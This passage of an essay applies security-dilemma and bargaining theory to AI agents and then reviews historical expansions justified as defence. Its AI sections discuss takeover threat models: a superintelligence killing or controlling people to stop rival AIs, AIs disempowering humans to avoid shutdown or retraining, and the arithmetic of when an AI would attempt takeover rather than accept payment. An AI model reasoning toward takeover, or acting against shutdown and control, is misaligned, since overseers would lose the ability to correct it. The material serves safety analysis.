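Telling defence from offence is harder than the table implies. Jervis noted that even fortifications, the clearest case of a defensive weapon, can help an aggressor protect one border while it attacks across another. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive but can also cover an advancing army. A peaceful state may also need offensive weapons to recover lost territory or help an ally. A state's choice of weapons is therefore some evidence of its motives, but seldom enough for observers to be sure of them.

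### Can security seekers recognise one another?

The political scientist Andrew Kydd was more optimistic. In *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997), he argued that states seeking only security do not fight each other, because they can learn each other's motives. A government reveals much about its motives through its ideology, its treatment of minorities and weaker neighbours, and the weapons it buys. Open domestic politics makes this evidence easier to read. On this view, when war breaks out, at least one side probably wanted more than security.

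As Glaser also argued, a gesture is convincing only if a greedy state would not make it. Suppose a peaceful state would gain 2 by moving from mutual armament to mutual cooperation, and a greedy state would gain 1.5 by persuading its neighbour to disarm and then exploiting it. If the neighbour is sure to respond by disarming, a concession that sacrifices 1.8 leaves a peaceful state better off and a greedy state worse off, so it is good evidence of peaceful motives. But if the greedy state would gain 3 by exploiting its neighbour, it would copy any concession that was worthwhile for a peaceful state.

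This simplified example illustrates the main result of a later model, in which trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation (Kydd, 2000, *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*). The argument assumes that peaceful agents value cooperation enough to take these risks, that others can see what they give up, and that their motives will not soon change.

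A guardian might fail on the first count. It values cooperation only for the safety it brings, and if a single betrayal would destroy its core, it may refuse even a small risk. A greedy neighbour with more to gain could then make bolder friendly gestures than the guardian.

The political scientist Barry Posen, whom Booth and Wheeler quote, shares Mearsheimer's view that states must assume the worst. In the stag hunt, this means setting *p* at zero whatever the evidence. A state that did so would never be exploited, but it could never reach the best outcome either. Posen's rule is sensible only if exploitation is so terrible, and arming so effective against it, that a state should be almost certain the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself.

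The dispute has produced more theory than evidence. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, wrote that there had been little empirical work on how states reassure each other.

### Promises that cannot bind

Even perfect knowledge of each other's motives may not prevent two sides from going to war. James Fearon explained why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fighting is destructive, so both sides would usually prefer some settlement to war. But one side may be unable to promise credibly that it will keep to the settlement once it is stronger.

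Suppose two states dispute a territory that yields 1 unit of value a year for ten years. The state that is stronger now has a 60 per cent chance of winning it in a war, but after a year its chance will fall to 30 per cent. Each side would lose 0.5 units of value by fighting.

Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.5, or 5.5, to the declining state. Both sides would do better by agreeing that it receives 60 per cent of the yield every year, which is worth 6 to it and 4 to its rival. After the first year, however, the rival can demand a new division, and the declining state would have to accept anything better than a war worth 0.3 × 9 − 0.5, or 2.2. Even if it received the entire yield in the first year, it could count on only 3.2 by waiting, so it attacks now.

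In this example, the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, not an attack by its rival. Neither state has misread the other, so the reassuring gestures in Kydd's model would not help. A slower shift in power would help, as would an outside authority able to enforce the agreement.

Fearon assumes that both sides are rational, foresee a large shift in power, cannot stop it by agreement, and want the same thing. The last assumption can fail for agents with narrow concerns. Two guardians that care about different planets, and need nothing from each other or from the space between them, have no territory to divide. They could still come into conflict if both wanted the same buffer zone or source of fuel, or if one demanded that the other disarm.

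Jervis noted that even leaders content with what they have cannot bind their successors. An artificial agent with a fixed goal might be better at keeping promises than a government, if others could verify that the goal was fixed and was the one the agent claimed to have.

### Humanity as a source of rivals

Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* applies the logic of preventive action to a superintelligence that is completely indifferent to people. Most of the argument concerns the energy the AI could get from the Sun and from living things, but one part does not depend on a need for resources. People who have just built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a match for the first even if humanity alone is not.

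Soares thought an AI would probably find it easier to kill people than to make everything it builds robust against an unknown rival, or to watch people closely enough to catch them building one, since they would try to evade the monitoring. This applies even to an AI with a goal that can be fully satisfied. In Fearon's terms, humanity is the party that may grow stronger, and it has no obvious way to credibly promise that nobody will ever build a rival.

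Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that Soares had not compared the quantities involved. Christiano estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion. Even a tiny preference for or against humans' survival would then determine whether it let them live. Another commenter thought that a powerful AI could easily assign several superintelligent guards to every human.

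Soares accepted that an AI was moderately likely to care slightly about something like humans, but stressed that the argument was about an AI that did not care at all. Such an AI would choose the easier option even if it were only slightly easier. The two positions are therefore compatible, and the disagreement is mostly about whether complete indifference is likely.

Christiano also distinguished between weak and powerful AIs. A weak AI fighting for control might find it hard to neutralise people without killing them, and one at war with other AIs might need humans' resources quickly to win. Christiano thought war between AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares expected one AI to gain a decisive advantage too quickly for long fights over resources to occur.

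The argument from rivals supports control more strongly than it supports killing. To prevent a rival, an AI would have to stop people from building one, perhaps by controlling the factories that make advanced computer chips. That would already be large-scale expansion. The AI would have a reason to go further and kill everyone only if control were unreliable or more trouble than killing.

### Making peace worth more than attack

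In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein model conflict between humans and AIs with different goals as a prisoner's dilemma. People can switch an AI off or retrain it to pursue other goals, and a capable AI may be able to disempower people. Each side then has a reason to attack, whatever it expects the other to do, although both would prefer peace.

Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to give AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. An AI with these rights could get much of what it wanted by trading, and so could its human partners. Many small deals would give both sides something to lose by attacking. They have less confidence in a bare promise not to switch AIs off, since people might gain by breaking it. Contracts are more credible because both sides benefit from a system that enforces them.

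Such rights would give a guardian an alternative to conquest. It could buy supplies, hire protection and pay neighbours to stay away from its core. But as in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, it would trade only while it gained more from trade than it would from force.

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's theory to AIs of roughly human ability and examines what could undermine such a peace. People may misjudge an AI's strength because its abilities are hard to measure and its inner workings are hard to interpret. A sudden increase in those abilities would also put humanity in the position of a declining state, tempted to act while it still could. Goldstein suggests, among other measures, better tests of what AIs can do, which would reveal the shift in power, and limits on how quickly they improve, which would slow it. Legal rights alone would not reveal or slow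 the shift.

### When a much stronger AI would trade

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI that is too strong for people to resist. The AI gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own. It can pay for the zinc or take it.

While governments can still punish the AI, it will buy the zinc if punishing it would harm people less than the theft would, because the threat is then credible. If punishment would do more harm than the theft, the AI knows governments will leave the theft unpunished.

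Thompson then removes the threat of punishment. If other AIs of equal strength control other areas, people can move some of their production to a rival's area. The local AI may therefore take only part of what they have, to keep them from leaving. If they have nowhere to go, it may still leave them something, because people who lose everything produce less afterwards.

The condition for restraint is the same in both cases. Let *S* be what the AI gains in the first period by taking everything, *s* what it gets in each later period after doing so, and *T* what it gets in every period by taking a moderate share. If it values the next period at a fraction *δ* of the present one, it limits itself to the moderate share when

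*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

With *S* at 10, *T* at 6 and *s* at 2, this holds if *δ* is at least 0.5. An AI that cared less about the next period would take everything at once.

In the hardest case, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything. People can protect themselves by producing just enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance and wait for delivery. Suppose the zinc will be worth 5 to the AI on delivery, net of the payment, and the AI could gain 3 now by doing something else. It will trade if it values the later period at least 0.6 times as much as the present one. Otherwise, it will leave people alone.

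Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if people can neither punish nor escape the AI and the AI is impatient. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because software has no natural lifespan.

The model is less reassuring than it first appears, because it gives an AI a reason not to ruin people but no reason to leave them free. An AI that taxes people forever already controls them. Thompson calls such an AI a rational autocrat and accepts that the same reasoning covers a rational slave-owner, who would keep people healthy only as far as that increased their output.

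It also requires people to produce something worth having. Thompson appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even if one of them is better at everything. A superintelligence might leave zinc to people while it worked on harder problems. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people would produce more than the AI could get from the land and energy they use. Soares points out that the number of horses fell sharply after the car was invented. An AI that could turn the same matter into a better trading partner would have no economic reason to keep people around.

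Thompson's AI is also greedy rather than afraid, so its patience protects people, because it mainly wants what they will produce. Patience endangers people when an AI mainly fears what they might build. Suppose that each period of taxation brings in 6 units, but also gives people another chance to build a rival that would destroy something the AI values at 10,000 units. If that chance is above about 0.06 per cent a period, the expected loss exceeds the tax, and a patient AI that could do nothing else about the danger would prefer to have no taxpayers at all.

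### Giving an AI what it wants

The 2026 proposal from Redwood Research to give AIs the inexpensive things they want is meant for AIs that developers still control. In an initial experiment, developers would have the AI choose, for a given task, between a guaranteed benefit, such as a high reward score or a sum of money, and a 99 per cent chance of whatever inexpensive thing it wants most. They would adjust the benefit until the AI had no clear preference, which would show that the benefit is worth about 99 per cent as much to the AI as the best inexpensive outcome. They would then provide it after each task unless they caught the AI undermining their control.

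Suppose the AI is 90 per cent confident that developers will keep their word, and suppose it gets nothing it values if they don't or if a takeover fails. Cooperation is then worth 0.99 × 0.90, or about 0.89, compared with 1 for a successful takeover. The AI would prefer takeover only if it were more than about 89 per cent confident of success.

In this example, trust matters more than generosity. Raising the offer from 99 to 100 per cent of what the AI wants would raise the threshold for attempting a takeover by less than one percentage point. Complete trust in the original offer would raise it to 99 per cent. If the AI thought developers had only an even chance of keeping their word, a takeover with a 50 per cent chance of success would be attractive.

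Such trust may be hard to establish because developers control much of what an AI sees and can influence what it believes. An AI might suspect that an offer is only a test, or that developers will stop paying once they no longer need its cooperation. Redwood Research therefore recommends that developers keep their promises even during experiments. This resembles the problem Butterfield described, since developers may know they are sincere but have no easy way to show it.

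Finding out what the AI wants is another obstacle. The proposal describes two trials in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, could choose either a donation to charity or a chance of something else it wanted. In one trial it reluctantly chose the donation, and in the other it declined to choose and said it had no lasting preferences of that kind. The answers may have been accurate, or the model may have thought that admitting to such preferences would look bad.

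Redwood Research lists further limits of the proposal. An AI may overestimate its ability to take over, in which case a high threshold for trying will not deter it. It may also work less hard once it has most of what it wants, and training it to work harder may make what it receives less satisfying. A vastly superhuman AI could be justifiably certain that a takeover would succeed, so the proposal is meant for weaker systems, particularly ones that could help with safety research.

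The most important condition for a narrowly concerned agent is that its preferences must be easy to satisfy. An AI that wants a high score on its present task meets this condition, because developers can fully satisfy it by giving it the score. Redwood Research considers preferences about distant places and the far future hard to satisfy, since developers have little control over either. An AI that wants its reward channel or its planet to be safe forever has such a preference. Developers can reward it today, but they cannot give it the centuries of protection it wants, and it may think it could provide that protection better itself.

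## Historical cases in which defence was the reason given for expansion

Governments that take foreign land often say they are protecting what they already have. Rome, Britain, Russia and Japan all built large empires partly on that argument, and the records of all four contain some version of the claim that keeping the core safe required controlling places far outside it.

Historical cases can show that people reason from defence to expansion and act on it, but not that this is inevitable, because a sample of empires leaves out the states that felt threatened and did not expand. Conquerors also have good reason to call a conquest defence, since this reassures neighbours and shifts the blame to the victim. What officials wrote to one another is better evidence than what they announced, although a general seeking honours may cite security to his own minister too.

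### Rome crosses the strait

In 264 BC Rome dominated the Italian peninsula but had never sent an army overseas. A band of Italian mercenaries called the Mamertines had seized Messana (modern Messina), just across the strait in Sicily, and then lost a battle to Syracuse, the strongest Greek city on the island. Some of them asked for help from Carthage, the North African power that held much of Sicily, while others offered the city to Rome.

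The Greek historian Polybius, writing about a century later, described the Roman debate in the chapter *The Mamertines and Rome*. Helping the Mamertines was embarrassing, because Rome had just executed some of its own citizens for seizing Rhegium, on the Italian side of the strait, in much the same way. But the Romans saw that Carthage already ruled in Africa, in Spain and on the islands west of Italy, and that with Messana it would soon crush Syracuse and control all of Sicily. Carthage would then surround Italy and have something "like a bridge" for crossing into it. On this account, Rome was protecting Italy and wanted Messana mainly to keep it out of Carthage's hands.

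Parts of that picture probably reflect some hindsight. Carthage made its great conquests in Spain only after 237 BC, and fifteen years before the crossing it had been Rome's ally against King Pyrrhus of Epirus. But the strait was a weak barrier, only about three kilometres wide at its narrowest. In a study of whether people in the third century BC treated it as a bridge or a divide, Bianchi notes that bands of soldiers had seized cities on both shores.

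Fear of Carthage did not settle the matter. Polybius says that the senate could not decide, and that the consuls, Rome's two chief magistrates, then persuaded the citizens partly by describing how much plunder each of them could expect. The nineteenth-century German historian Theodor Mommsen also writes in *The History of Rome* that the senate reached no decision. He says the citizens acted from a lively sense of the power they had built up, which sounds more like confidence than fear. This part of Polybius's account also calls for some caution, because he drew partly on Fabius Pictor, a Roman senator who may have preferred to blame the crowd for a long and terrible war.

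According to the theory of *defensive imperialism*, which scholars trace to Mommsen, Rome acquired its empire mostly by removing threats to itself and its allies. Maurice Holleaux applied the theory to Rome's wars in Greece. H. H. Scullard argued that Rome's main motive in 264 BC was to defend Italy from an immediate Carthaginian threat. The best evidence for the theory is that Rome was slow to annex what it conquered. After defeating Philip V of Macedon in 197 BC, it declared the Greek cities free and withdrew all its troops within three years.

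William Harris argued in *War and Imperialism in Republican Rome* (1979) that security was often Rome's justification for war but much less often the main cause. Rome went to war almost every year, its politicians needed military glory to win office, and its armies came home with slaves and loot. Harris accepted that Rome had to act against Macedonia in the mid-second century BC, but not that it had to act against Carthage, which it destroyed in 146 BC.

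Harris changed most historians' minds, though his critics thought he dismissed evidence of real threats too quickly. They also pointed out that Rome drew no regular revenue from the states it defeated between 200 and 148 BC, except for Macedonia. That weakens an explanation based on profit, although a victorious general could still bring home a fortune.

Arthur Eckstein replied to Harris with a version of structural realism. He argued that Rome was warlike, but so were its neighbours, and all of them lived in an unusually brutal anarchy. In the Greek east, he wrote, Rome's method was to "smash and leave": it broke a dangerous power, went home and kept only a sphere of influence. Eckstein's argument explains why Rome would have been ferocious even if it had wanted only to survive. But a greedy state in the same surroundings would have been ferocious too, so the argument doesn't establish that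 survival was all Rome wanted.

More recent historians tend not to choose between defence and aggression as the explanation for Roman expansion. John Rich concluded that no single cause can account for it, and Paul Burton called the division into defensive and aggressive behaviour a dead end. That seems right for the crossing to Sicily. Fear of Carthage gave Romans a respectable reason for the war, which was also popular because they hoped for plunder. Both motives favoured crossing, so nobody can infer from the vote whether either alone would have been enough.

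In 238 BC, while Carthage was recovering from a mutiny, Rome seized Sardinia, and even Polybius could find no reasonable pretext for it. Carthage made up for its losses by expanding in Spain, which became the base for Hannibal's invasion of Italy in 218 BC. Rome then kept Spain, partly to keep Carthage from returning, and needed almost two centuries to subdue it. The land route to Spain ran through southern Gaul, so Rome secured that region too in the 120s BC. In 58 BC Julius Caesar justified his first campaign in the rest of Gaul by citing the danger to the southern province.

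Polybius also thought that victory over Hannibal first encouraged the Romans to reach for Greece and Asia. If he was right, a war that began in fear left the Romans wanting more territory. An agent with a fixed final goal would not come to want territory for its own sake, but it might still expand to protect what it already held, as Rome did to guard the road to Spain.

### From India to the upper Nile

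British governments in the nineteenth century treated India almost as part of the core. India gave Britain an army, a huge market and much of its standing as a great power. After the Suez Canal opened in 1869, the shortest sea route to India ran through Egypt, and by 1882 about four-fifths of the shipping in the canal was British.

Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher's *Africa and the Victorians* (1961) is the classic account of British expansion in Africa as a defensive policy. It is based largely on the papers of ministers and officials. The statesmen it describes have little interest in African land or trade. They want safe routes to India through Suez and around the Cape of Good Hope, and they take territory when a local crisis seems to endanger one of those routes.

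In Egypt, the crisis was a nationalist movement led by an army officer, Ahmad Urabi, against a ruler who depended on foreign creditors. William Gladstone's government had come to office criticising imperial adventures, but it bombarded Alexandria in July 1882 and defeated Urabi in September. It announced that British troops would leave soon, though the last of the garrison did not leave until 1956.

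Leaving Egypt would have meant trusting whoever governed it next, and by about 1889 the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, had decided to stay. From then on, Britain had to protect Egypt itself. Egypt depends on the Nile for water, and in 1893 a French engineer, Victor Prompt, explained in a lecture how a dam far upstream could ruin the country. Britain declared a protectorate over Uganda, near the river's source, in 1894. It reconquered Sudan between 1896 and 1898, and then forced a small French expedition to leave Fashoda.

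Britain also built a railway from the coast to Lake Victoria for more than five million pounds. It encouraged European farmers to settle along the line in what is now Kenya, partly to provide freight for the trains. Nobody in 1882 had thought that defending India would require settling Europeans in the Kenyan highlands.

The historian A. G. Hopkins argued in 1986 that the canal had not been in danger. Urabi left it open even after the British attacked, and it was the British army that seized it, to use as a route for its march on Cairo. The nationalists were a more obvious threat to foreign investors. About half of Egypt's state revenue went on its debt to them, and Britain and France were supervising its finances. Gladstone had more than a third of his own investments in Egyptian bonds. Hopkins and Peter Cain later developed this argument into a general account of British expansion that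 gives more weight to the interests of London finance than to the route to India.

Official papers may understate the role of finance, because ministers could more respectably write to one another about the route to India than about bondholders. The defensive explanation is much stronger for the upper Nile, where there was hardly any trade or investment to protect and British merchants showed little interest. Protecting the route to India explains very little of Britain's expansion on the Niger, where British merchants already had a large trade in palm oil.

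A chain of defensive steps can therefore begin with a step taken for another reason. Britain may have entered Egypt largely to protect Egypt's creditors, and then entered Uganda and Sudan to protect its position in Egypt. The officials who planned the later steps saw that position as part of what they had to defend.

By December 1918, Britain's defence of India had reached so far west that a cabinet committee was discussing whether to keep British troops in the Caucasus, some 2,000 kilometres from the Indian frontier. Arthur Balfour, then foreign secretary, complained that the gateways of India kept moving further away. Every five years or so, he said, he found a new area that Britain had to guard for India's sake, and he did not know how much further west the General Staff would go. He did not get a clear answer, but the expansion did stop. The last British troops left the Caucasus in 1920,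 and Britain had sometimes drawn back on India's north-west frontier before then.

### Russia looks for a frontier

On 21 November 1864 the Russian foreign minister, Prince Alexander Gorchakov, sent a circular to Russian diplomats abroad justifying the country's advance into Central Asia as protection for its border. He argued that a civilised state with nomads on its border has to punish their raids. If it then withdraws, they take that for weakness, so it has to build forts among them and bring them under control. The tribes it has subdued then suffer raids from others further away, and the state must deal with those in the same way. In such a situation, he wrote, "the greatest difficulty consists in knowing how to stop". He compared Russia's position with that of the United States, the Netherlands, France in Algeria and Britain in India.

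He also indicated that Russia's frontier should take in the nomads and stop where settled farming peoples began, because a government could have orderly relations with settled peoples. Russian troops had just reached that limit at Chimkent, now Shymkent in southern Kazakhstan. Seven months later General Mikhail Cherniaev stormed Tashkent, a trading city of at least 100,000 people beyond it. Russia took Samarkand in 1868, Khiva in 1873 and Merv, near the Afghan border, in 1884.

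British politicians accused Russia of breaking its word, but in May 1885 the Duke of Argyll told the House of Lords that they had misread Gorchakov's circular. According to Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, he argued that it stated principles but made no promises. On his reading, Russia would annex any state that was not sufficiently organised, and Russian officials would decide which states those were. Khiva and Merv could both be annexed by that standard. Argyll added that Britain had annexed territories with 13 million inhabitants to its Indian empire within 45 years. If he was right about the circular, Gorchakov had not lied, but the circular hardly limited Russian expansion.

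Gorchakov wrote for foreign readers, but the historian Alexander Morrison, in *‘Nechto Eroticheskoe’, 'Courir après l'ombre'?*, examined what Russian officials had been telling one another since the late 1850s. The first half of the title comes from the interior minister, who wrote in his diary that nobody knew why Cherniaev had taken Tashkent and that there was "something erotic" about everything Russia did at the edge of its empire. Morrison explains the expansion mostly in terms of supplies.

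In 1853 and 1854 Russia established two forts, Perovskii and Vernoe, which moved its frontier more than 1,000 kilometres south. They were meant to protect Kazakh nomads, whom Russia regarded as its subjects, against the khanate of Khoqand. But a wide gap separated the two lines of forts, and much of the land around them was too poor to feed a garrison. By 1861 the steppe forts cost up to 700,000 silver roubles a year, while the tax on the nomads' tents brought in no more than 200,000. Attempts to settle Russian farmers nearby had failed. The governor of Orenburg, Alexander Bezak, proposed advancing to Tashkent, which had grain and timber for the forts and where he hoped to collect up to 1.35 million roubles a year.

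Several officials warned against further expansion. State Counsellor Artsimovich had written that "any conquest along the vast frontiers of Russia is an evil". He wanted to return to the old lines because he thought the only lasting frontier was the one where the Russian population ended. The governor of Western Siberia, Alexander Duhamel, warned that expenses would grow the deeper Russia went into Asia, and that taking Tashkent meant chasing shadows.

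Rear Admiral Butakov agreed that the forts had brought nothing but expense, but he refused to give them up because he thought Russia's honour was now at stake and abandoning the nomads to Khoqand would be shameful. In 1863 the war minister, Dmitrii Miliutin, told a committee that the forts had to be accepted as a historical fact, even if founding them had been a mistake. The finance minister opposed any further advance but agreed that it was too late to ask whether Russia had ever needed the region. The officials had come to see the forts, the nomads and the prestige of holding both as things to protect in their own right.

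The frontier also moved for geographical reasons. Morrison's companion article, *Russia, Khoqand, and the Search for a “Natural” Frontier, 1863–1865* (2014), traces the ministers' attempts to find a natural boundary. The 1863 plan placed the frontier on the summit of the Qara-Tau mountains, which Miliutin had never seen. Orders in January 1864 treated that frontier as temporary, to be replaced later by a line along the River Arys, by way of Chimkent.

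The mountains proved hard to cross and had little water. Russian columns had captured two towns that June, and the only known road between them ran through Chimkent, where Khoqand was gathering troops. Cherniaev took Chimkent in September, earlier than planned. Gorchakov then admitted that the town had been on the planned line only because everyone had thought it lay on Russia's side of the river.

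Miliutin decided that a river could not serve as a border, since Russia needed both banks to keep its communications open. Rather than pull the troops back across the river, he concluded that the border must run somewhere beyond Chimkent. He hoped it could follow a mountain spur or a watershed on the way to Tashkent, and left the choice to Cherniaev.

#### Ambition, cotton and the British

If the aim was to stop advancing, Cherniaev was a poor person to trust with that choice. Soon after taking Chimkent, he attacked Tashkent, failed, and left the assault out of his reports. Duhamel wrote to him that he could not understand how a reconnaissance had turned into the storming of such a large city. In his memoirs, Miliutin later attributed the conquest of 1865 to Cherniaev's ambition too.

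Morrison thinks that this lets the ministers off lightly. They had been discussing the annexation of Tashkent for years. They had decorated Cherniaev for Chimkent, and the tsar had called it a glorious affair. In 1865 the new governor of Orenburg told Cherniaev to help turn Tashkent into a vassal state free of Khoqand, which he could hardly do without first driving out Khoqand's garrison. On Morrison's account, commanders had much more influence on when Russia advanced than on where. Vague orders suited the ministers, who could keep what a general won and disown him if he lost. (The political scientist Nicholas Anderson has collected data on how often empires grew through unauthorised conquests.)

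Soviet historians argued that Russia expanded for economic reasons: the American Civil War had cut off its cotton supply, so Moscow's textile manufacturers wanted Central Asia's cotton. Morrison finds hardly any mention of cotton in the military's debates. The price in Russia did rise, from about 7 roubles a pood (16 kilograms) in 1860 to more than 18 in 1863, but merchants from the neighbouring khanate of Bukhara responded by bringing 67 per cent more cotton, so Russia could get it without conquering them. In the first part of 1865 the army detained Bukharan merchants and impounded their goods, which would have hurt the cotton trade.

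Morrison may slightly understate the role of rivalry with Britain, which he treats as very minor. He quotes Bezak ridiculing the rumour that the British would launch steamers on the Amu-Darya river, which is good evidence that Bezak did not fear a British attack. But Miliutin wrote to Gorchakov in 1861 that control of Khoqand would let Russia threaten British India in a European war. Miliutin seems to have wanted Khoqand both to secure the frontier and to put pressure on London.

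Khoqand may have been less dangerous than the Russians believed. One of its officials, Mullah Yunus, recalled advising its ruler in March 1864 to use a lull to send Russia a peace embassy. He wrote this some forty years later, when he knew the outcome. Still, Russia had already settled its plans for that year's campaign by March, and they did not depend on what Khoqand did next.

Security was a genuine motive in this case, since officials argued about it privately, using figures. But much of what they wanted to secure was a set of forts they had built only ten years earlier.

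### Japan's line of advantage

Yamagata Aritomo, a general who became prime minister of Japan, turned the same reasoning into a doctrine. In December 1890 he told the country's first parliament that a nation had to guard two lines. The *line of sovereignty* was its own border. The *line of advantage* enclosed the nearby area that the border's safety depended on, which for Japan meant Korea.

Muranaka (2004), in *The Background of the National-Defense Strategy Conversion in Japan*, connects the idea with Lorenz von Stein, a professor in Vienna who used the German term *Interessensphäre* (sphere of interest). Japan formally adopted an offensive strategy only in 1907, but Muranaka traces it to the 1890 speech.

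At that point, Yamagata hoped that several powers would jointly guarantee Korea's neutrality, and he did not ask for Korea itself. He was worried that Russia's planned railway across Siberia would let it move troops to the Pacific. The Korean online magazine PPSS describes the Japanese aim in the 1880s as a Korean government independent of China and Russia but deferential to Japan, which would have made Korea a buffer. But the doctrine set no limit on expansion, because once Korea was inside the line of sovereignty, Japan needed a new line of advantage beyond it.

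| Step | Stated or likely defensive aim | New exposure |
|---|---|---|
| War with China, 1894–95 | End Chinese control of Korea | Russia moved into southern Manchuria, next to Korea |
| War with Russia, 1904–05, and annexation of Korea, 1910 | Keep Russia out of Korea | A land border to defend, and a leased port and railway in Manchuria |
| Conquest of Manchuria, 1931–32 | Protect the railway and shield Korea | Long frontiers with the Soviet Union and northern China |
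| Advance into northern China, and full-scale war from 1937 | Protect Manchuria from the south | Hundreds of thousands of troops in China, with no end to the war in sight |
| Occupation of French Indochina, 1940–41 | Cut China's supply routes | The United States stopped selling Japan oil |
| Attacks on Pearl Harbor and Southeast Asia, December 1941 | Capture oil and keep the American fleet away from it | An ocean perimeter thousands of kilometres long |

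Japan first expanded in response to a real danger. In 1895 Russia, Germany and France made Japan give back the peninsula at the southern tip of Manchuria that it had just won from China, and three years later Russia leased the same peninsula. A Japanese government that cared only about the home islands could reasonably have worried about Korea.

After 1905, the dangers Japan faced came increasingly from its own expansion. The United States had been supplying about four-fifths of Japan's oil, but cut it off in 1941 because of Japan's expansion in China and Indochina. Japan then started a wider war to secure oil, which it needed largely for the war it was already fighting in China. In the imperial declaration of December 1941, Japan said it was fighting for its existence and in self-defence.

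Japan could have tried to get the oil back by agreeing to leave China. In October 1941 the army minister, Tojo Hideki, argued against this in cabinet. He said that giving way would throw away the results of the war in China, which would endanger Manchuria and so weaken Japan's hold on Korea. This is the sequence in the table, in reverse order. Because Tojo was speaking privately to colleagues, his argument is much better evidence of the mechanism than the declaration. It also shows how hard expansion is to reverse once each holding depends on the next.

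Japan had other motives from the start. PPSS also notes that in the 1870s, 90 per cent of Korea's exports went to Japan, and later Japanese governments wanted Manchuria's coal, soya beans and farmland. Japan did not act as a single agent, either. In September 1931, officers of the army that guarded the Manchurian railway blew up part of the track, blamed the Chinese and began conquering the region without the cabinet's approval. Jack Snyder's explanation, in which domestic groups back one another's plans for expansion, fits the 1930s well.

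A unified agent with better judgement might have stopped at Korea, or before it. Japan's leaders kept expanding, and in 1945 Japan lost every territory in the table. The home islands, which Yamagata's two lines were meant to protect, came under foreign occupation for almost seven years.

### Israel's buffer zones

Israel's recent expansion in the name of defence has been on a much smaller scale. On 7 October 2023, fighters led by the Palestinian group Hamas crossed from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people in Israel. The government concluded that fences and warning systems were not enough and that the army had to stand between Israel's enemies and its border towns. In April 2025 the defence minister, Israel Katz, said troops would remain in security zones in Gaza, Lebanon and Syria under any temporary or permanent arrangement.

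The Israeli army was due to leave Lebanon in February 2025 under a ceasefire, but it kept five hilltop positions there. In Gaza, the ceasefire of October 2025 left it in control of about 53 per cent of the territory, behind a "yellow line" that its chief of staff described that December as a new border.

The Syrian case most resembles the older ones. Israel captured the Golan Heights in 1967, partly to stop Syrian guns from shelling the villages below. It later settled the heights, and a zone patrolled by the United Nations separated them from the rest of Syria. When the Syrian government fell in December 2024, Israeli troops moved into that zone and on to the summit of Mount Hermon. The Israeli government said it was protecting the residents of the Golan, so defence was now the stated reason for moving beyond land that Israel had first taken partly for defence.

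United Nations officials said the move violated the 1974 agreement with Syria. Human rights groups have documented the demolition of homes and farmland to clear the zone in Gaza. Some critics doubt that defence is the only motive, because cabinet members openly want to build Israeli settlements there. Others think the zones will fail as a defence. Israel held a similar strip of southern Lebanon from 1985 to 2000, and the armed group Hezbollah built much of its strength and reputation by fighting the occupation.

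Supporters draw the opposite lesson from the same history. Israel left southern Lebanon in 2000 and Gaza in 2005, and its enemies armed themselves on the land it gave up. Their argument resembles Gorchakov's claim that withdrawal looks like weakness, and it has the same drawback, since it counts against leaving any zone at any time. Israel has not always followed that reasoning. It captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt in 1967 and returned it by 1982 in exchange for a peace treaty and strict limits on the troops Egypt could keep there.

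## Historical cases in which a threatened power held back

In the 1860s and 1870s, the British rulers of India wanted to protect it from Russia, whose armies were conquering Central Asia, but they tried opposite policies. John Lawrence, viceroy from 1864 to 1869, refused to advance beyond the existing frontier. Lord Lytton, who became viceroy in 1876, advanced beyond it and invaded Afghanistan in 1878. These policies are easier to compare than most cases of expansion and restraint, which usually involve different states with different things to protect and different enemies.

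### Lawrence's case for staying put

By 1849 Britain had conquered Sind and the Punjab, and its territory ended near the foot of the mountains between the Indus plain and Afghanistan. It had tried once to control Afghanistan, by putting a ruler of its choosing on the throne in Kabul in 1839, but Afghans destroyed almost the entire British garrison as it retreated in January 1842.

Under the *close border* policy, British officials governed the plains and left the mountain tribes beyond them to run their own affairs. Peters (1968), in *The Problem of the North-West Frontier of India*, counts thirty punitive expeditions against the tribes between 1849 and 1877, but the troops withdrew afterwards.

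Lawrence treated Afghanistan in much the same way. When the sons of its late ruler fought over the throne, he dealt with whoever held Kabul and helped nobody. He sent money and muskets to one of them, Sher Ali, only after Sher Ali had won. Contemporaries called this "masterly inactivity". Wallace (2014), in *'Masterly inactivity'*, considers the expression alluring but misleading.

One of Lawrence's reasons was distance. In a minute of October 1867, he pointed out that the Russians' supply line grew longer as they advanced towards India, while Britain's stayed the same. A British army that marched out to meet them would have given up that advantage.

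Lawrence also thought advancing was too expensive, and complained of spending fortunes on barren ridges and "ever vanishing frontier lines". Some officers wanted to occupy Quetta, a town beyond the Bolan Pass on the southern route into Afghanistan. The commander-in-chief, Sir William Mansfield, estimated that this would take 9,000 men, when only 2,000 were guarding the whole Sind frontier, and thought it better to defend the pass from the Indian end.

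Lawrence also expected the Afghans and the tribes to fight whichever empire entered their land first. If Britain left them alone, they would resist a Russian invasion, and British troops could then enter the mountains as their allies.

Peters thinks that Lawrence's memory of the Indian rebellion of 1857 influenced him most. During the rebellion, he had been inclined to give the frontier city of Peshawar to the Afghans. As viceroy, he thought Russia was more likely to stir up another revolt in India than to invade, and soldiers stationed in Kabul or Kandahar could not have put down a revolt there.

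Lawrence wanted the two empires to agree on a boundary between their spheres of influence, and Britain to warn Russia that an advance beyond a certain point would mean war all over the world. He could do without forts in Afghanistan partly because Britain could hurt Russia elsewhere.

### The forward school

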